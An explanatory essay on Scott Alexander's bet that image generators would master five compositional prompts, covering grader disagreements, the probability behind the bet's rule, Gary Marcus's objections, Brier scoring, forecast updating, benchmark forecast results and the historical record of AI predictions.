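In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Google didn't allow Imagen to draw people, so he had replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it wore a hat. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right and got a third right on its 11th attempt, one attempt over the limit.

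Many readers disagreed with Alexander's scoring. Surge AI, a company that rates the output of AI systems, had ten of its workers judge the Imagen pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, because the "bell" looked like a globe and may not have been attached to the llama. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander accepted a score of 1/5 and agreed to wait.

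Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, repeated the exercise with five raters and newer image generators. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024), he reported that DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cats and two of its ten farmers right, but none of its llamas, ravens or astronauts. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed.

| Test | Generator | Graded by | Prompts passed |
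|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| The same pictures | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Surge AI | 0 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Someone else who tried Imagen 3 in late 2024 gave it 4/5, failing only the raven. Alexander gave it 3/5 because he also failed the fox, which he didn't think had lipstick. Even 3/5 would have won him the bet, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet run until its deadline.

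On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right. According to Alexander, each picture was its first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Alexander's post says the winning generator came out in May 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March and says the release began that day. The bet could therefore probably have been won at least two months before the deadline. Alexander's original guess of "a few months" was still too optimistic, because by Surge AI's marking, the generators it tested were failing after a year and a half.

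### Disagreement between graders

Alexander and Surge AI's raters looked at the same Imagen pictures and mostly differed in how generous they were. Alexander made an allowance that the raters didn't, because he thought that having to draw a robot had made the farmer harder to draw. When Surge AI asked 20 people to compare the generators, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2's farmers to Imagen's, although Alexander had passed only Imagen's.

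Ambiguous prompts caused some of the trouble. "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that the man wears the hat. Most raters decided that the hat belonged on the cat, but putting it on the man would also have been a reasonable interpretation.

Surge AI also had people describe the pictures without seeing the prompts. None of them mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail or a cathedral. Blind descriptions stop graders from seeing what they expect to see, but they can be too strict, because people leave out things they have noticed. Nobody who described a cat picture mentioned a factory, but nine of the ten raters who knew the prompt accepted one of those pictures.

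In 2024 Chen used blind descriptions to check the two best astronaut pictures from DALL-E 3, and neither got the whole scene right. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person thought the fox had a cherry in its mouth and another thought its tongue was sticking out.

A checklist written in 2022 could have prevented many of these arguments. For the llama, the items might have been whether there was a bell, whether it was attached to the tail, and whether the rider was a child. An odd number of graders could have voted on each item. Some cases would still have been borderline. Even in 2025, Gwern had to decide whether the basketball was red, and accepted it partly because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

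### What the rule measured

The "right in every detail" standard was less demanding than it sounds. The generator had ten chances at each of the five prompts and needed to succeed on only three prompts, so three good pictures out of 50 could be enough.

Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of getting any one picture right, and each picture is independent of the others. The chance that all ten pictures for a prompt are wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, so the chance of at least one good picture is 0.651. The chance of passing three, four or five prompts is then:

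10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ = 0.77

A generator that gets nine pictures out of ten wrong would therefore win the bet about 77% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much harder the bet would have been if only the first picture for each prompt had counted.

| Chance that a picture is right | Chance of at least one good picture in ten | Chance of winning the bet | Chance if only first pictures counted |
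|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 50% |

Real generators find some prompts much harder than others. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right (22%). It would almost certainly have won if those successes had been spread evenly across the prompts, but it lost because nine of them were for the cat prompt. The rule therefore required little reliability, but it did require a generator to handle several different arrangements.

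This makes a win by itself weak evidence of strong ability. A generator that was right 90% of the time would almost always win, and one that was right 10% of the time would win 77% of the time. A win should therefore raise the odds that the generator was the better one by a factor of about 1.3 (1 divided by 0.77). A loss would have been much stronger evidence that it was the worse one, because the better generator would almost never lose.

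GPT-4o did more than the bet required. A generator that succeeds 10% of the time would get five prompts right on the first attempt in only one of 100,000 trials, and one that succeeds 55% of the time would do so in only 5% of trials. If Alexander's account of the first attempts is accurate, GPT-4o was probably right more than half the time on prompts like these.

### Whether the win settled the argument

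In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet, but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, and developers can create extra training examples for any known problem, so success on those prompts might not carry over to others.

Marcus therefore tried new ones. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters lined up on a stage, including a person with one arm, a three-headed bear, a dog with five legs and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

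Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that it was trivial to show GPT-4o succeeding on other prompts about as hard as the original five. Marcus's own article supports this by reporting that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. GPT-4o can't have managed this just by memorising pictures of llamas and ravens. It may have trained on many similar prompts, but such training could also produce a general skill.

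The stage prompt differs from the bet's prompts in at least two ways. It has more details to keep track of, and several of them are body parts in unusual numbers. A tester could separate the effects of these differences by asking for the three-headed bear alone. If that fails too, the difficulty is with drawing unusual bears. If it works, the difficulty is more likely to be with keeping track of all the details.

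Alexander had found a similar limit. GPT-4o failed when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a red basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. He compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't hold all of it in working memory. He admits that he can't prove this, and that the comparison is imperfect because the model has the prompt available the whole time. He expects better results once a system can draw part of a picture, check the prompt, and continue.

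More broadly, he sees no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. AI systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and when the patterns are as deep as those people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He still sees a large gap in what he calls mental agency, but considers it a difference of degree. Marcus thinks the failures come from limits inherent in language models.

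The bet can't settle whether an ability-based or a model-based account of understanding is right. On an ability-based account, Alexander's view is reasonable, and the question is how many kinds of prompt a generator can handle. On a model-based account, someone would have to find out what happens inside GPT-4o when it puts the bell on the llama's tail, which neither Alexander nor Vitor did. The result doesn't settle Vitor's claim about world models either, because GPT-4o may have a world model, or Vitor may have been wrong that these prompts require one.

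Marcus ended with a new prediction that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" is as vague as Simon's "visible future", but a test could make it precise. For example, someone unconnected with either side could write 20 new prompts with five relationships each, and the prediction would come true if the best generator got fewer than 15 prompts right at the first attempt. A few human illustrators should draw the same scenes, since they might also make mistakes such as leaving out a wheel.

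### Moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after seeing the result, to avoid admitting that you were wrong. But a result can also show that the original standard was a poor proxy, as the researchers behind the Winograd Schema Challenge concluded when programs beat it. The two can look alike because in both cases someone says that the test didn't show much.

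One way to tell them apart is to check whether the person accepts the result of the original forecast. Vitor conceded, and Marcus wrote that Alexander had won. It also helps to check whether the objection came before the result. In June 2022 Marcus had already told Alexander that the general problem mattered, not the particular prompts. Chen, who expected Alexander to win, asked in January 2024 how well the bet measured image understanding.

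A third check is to ask what the critic would have said about the opposite result. Someone who would have treated a failure on the five prompts as proof that AI lacks compositionality can't dismiss a success just because there were only five. They can weigh the two results differently for a reason that doesn't depend on which one they prefer. Here, a failure is stronger evidence than a success because a capable generator would almost never lose the bet, but a poor one would often win.

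Optimists can change the terms of a bet after making it, too. Alexander's first claim of victory depended on robots that weren't in the original prompts and on a generous view of what a farmer looks like. His 2025 post says that he and Vitor had agreed to the robots. But after Vitor complained, Alexander admitted in *Open Thread 390* that he had "slightly shifted terms", announced his victory and retracted it, all without consulting Vitor, and he apologised. Bettors can avoid this by requiring both sides to approve any change in writing before they see new results.

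### The Brier score

Alexander and Vitor each took a side without giving a probability, so the outcome doesn't show how well either of them judged the odds. Metaculus did collect probabilities, in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), on whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The combined forecast of 85 people was 90%, and the question resolved No. Alexander reports that prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, and that some of them were furious with Chen.

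The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. For the 90% forecast it is (0.90 − 0)², or 0.81.

| Forecast | Brier score after No | Brier score if the answer had been Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 62% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome punishes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. Stating 70% gives them the best (lowest) expected score, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they exaggerate to 100%, they can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, and if they play safe with 50%, they will get 0.25 whatever happens.

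Even a perfect forecaster sometimes gets a score as bad as 0.81, because one in ten of the events they give a 90% chance should fail to happen. This could have been one of those times. The outcome also depended on how strict Chen would be, so someone might have judged the progress of AI well but misjudged Chen's strictness.

A longer record is more informative. If someone makes ten forecasts of 90% and one event doesn't happen, their average Brier score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10, or 0.09, which is the expected score if 90% is the right probability for each event. If four events don't happen, the average is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. If the 90% forecasts were accurate and the questions independent, four or more failures in ten would occur only about 1.3% of the time. But ten questions about the same image generator may not be independent, since they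 could all go wrong for one reason, such as a delayed release.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. Metaculus also calculates a peer score, which compares a forecast with others on the same question, so that zero is average. The combined forecast on the 2023 question was badly wrong but got +3.2, slightly better than average. Most of the individual forecasters had evidently been wrong too.

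### Updating before the deadline

A forecaster can learn something before the deadline. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will reach a certain milestone within ten years, and thinks it is equally likely to happen in any year if it hasn't happened already. The chance of ten years without it is 20%, so the chance of five years without it is √0.20, or about 45%. If five years pass without it, the chance that it will happen in the remaining five is 1 − 0.45, or 55%. After nine years without it, the chance that it will happen in the final year is 15%.

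Someone who still says 80% after five years has therefore become more optimistic about the remaining years, whether or not they realise it. They may have a good reason, but they should be able to say what it is.

The answer is different if there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't be reached within the ten years and the other 80% is spread evenly over the decade. Five years without reaching the milestone then remove 40 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the 60 that remain, 40 are for the next five years, so the forecast falls to 67%. If the milestone instead depends entirely on a computer that won't be ready until year eight, five years without reaching it are no evidence against it, and the forecast should stay at 80%. It is best to write down the assumption at the start, because it is tempting to choose a convenient one later.

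Partial progress also matters. Someone who gave Alexander an 80% chance of winning in June 2022, and then updated only on the time that had passed, would have lowered that to about 53% by January 2024. But by then the graders' score had risen from 0/5 to 2/5, and two astronaut pictures had come close. Chen was still confident that the bet would be won by 2025, which was reasonable given the evidence.

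To score a forecast that changes, a tester can average its Brier scores over time. Suppose the event didn't happen. A forecaster who put its probability at 90% throughout the first half of 2023 and 30% throughout the second half would score (0.81 + 0.09)/2, or 0.45. One who stayed at 90% would score 0.81. Forecasters who join late have an easier task, so the tester should compare them only with others' forecasts from the same days.

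### Forecasts that resolve to a number

A forecast about a benchmark score can be scored without anyone having to judge, for example, whether a fox in a picture is wearing lipstick. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, predicted the best scores that AI would reach by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
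| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average. A forecast of no change from the starting scores would have missed by about 30. The forecasters therefore anticipated most of the progress, although they underestimated it on Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting their Cybench results if they were high, because high scores might suggest that a model was dangerous.

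People can still dispute numerical results. The OSWorld result was first recorded as 66.3% and later corrected to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and newer models that might have scored higher had not been tested. But these disputes are about records, which someone can check, and none of them would turn a good forecast into a bad one.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill. A fourth question, about persuasion,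 had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

Forecasts about money and public opinion were further off. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task before 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the 2025 results gave little reason to prefer either group's long-term view.

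### The record of past predictions

Predictions about when AI will match people have a much worse record. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else.

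More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. If people had been responding to progress, the predicted wait should have shrunk over the decades. Armstrong and colleagues also looked for signs that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found none.

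They suggest that the record is poor because people who predict human-level AI decades ahead get almost no feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. The collection ends in 2012, before most of the systems people now argue about, so it can't show how accurate recent forecasts are. Annual benchmark forecasts do provide regular feedback, but only about benchmarks.

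Expertise has been an unreliable guide in some famous cases. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They knew as much about computers as almost anyone, but they were far too optimistic. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. Armstrong and colleagues found his criticisms remarkably accurate. These cases are famous partly because they are surprising, so they don't show that outsiders usually do better.

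People can disagree even about a forecaster's past accuracy. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil credit him with 127 correct or "essentially correct" predictions out of 147, or 86%. Dan Luu, who has graded the records of well-known futurists, checked the list cited for that figure and put his accuracy at 7%. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions from one of Kurzweil's books. By the volunteers' ratings, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's assessment of himself was very inaccurate. When assessments differ this much, a percentage is of little use unless readers can check the individual predictions and verdicts.

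The percentage also depends on what someone chooses to predict. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. Easy questions can also produce a good Brier score. To find out whether Caplan is a better forecaster than Kurzweil, someone would have to ask both for probabilities on the same questions on the same day, and have a third person grade the answers.
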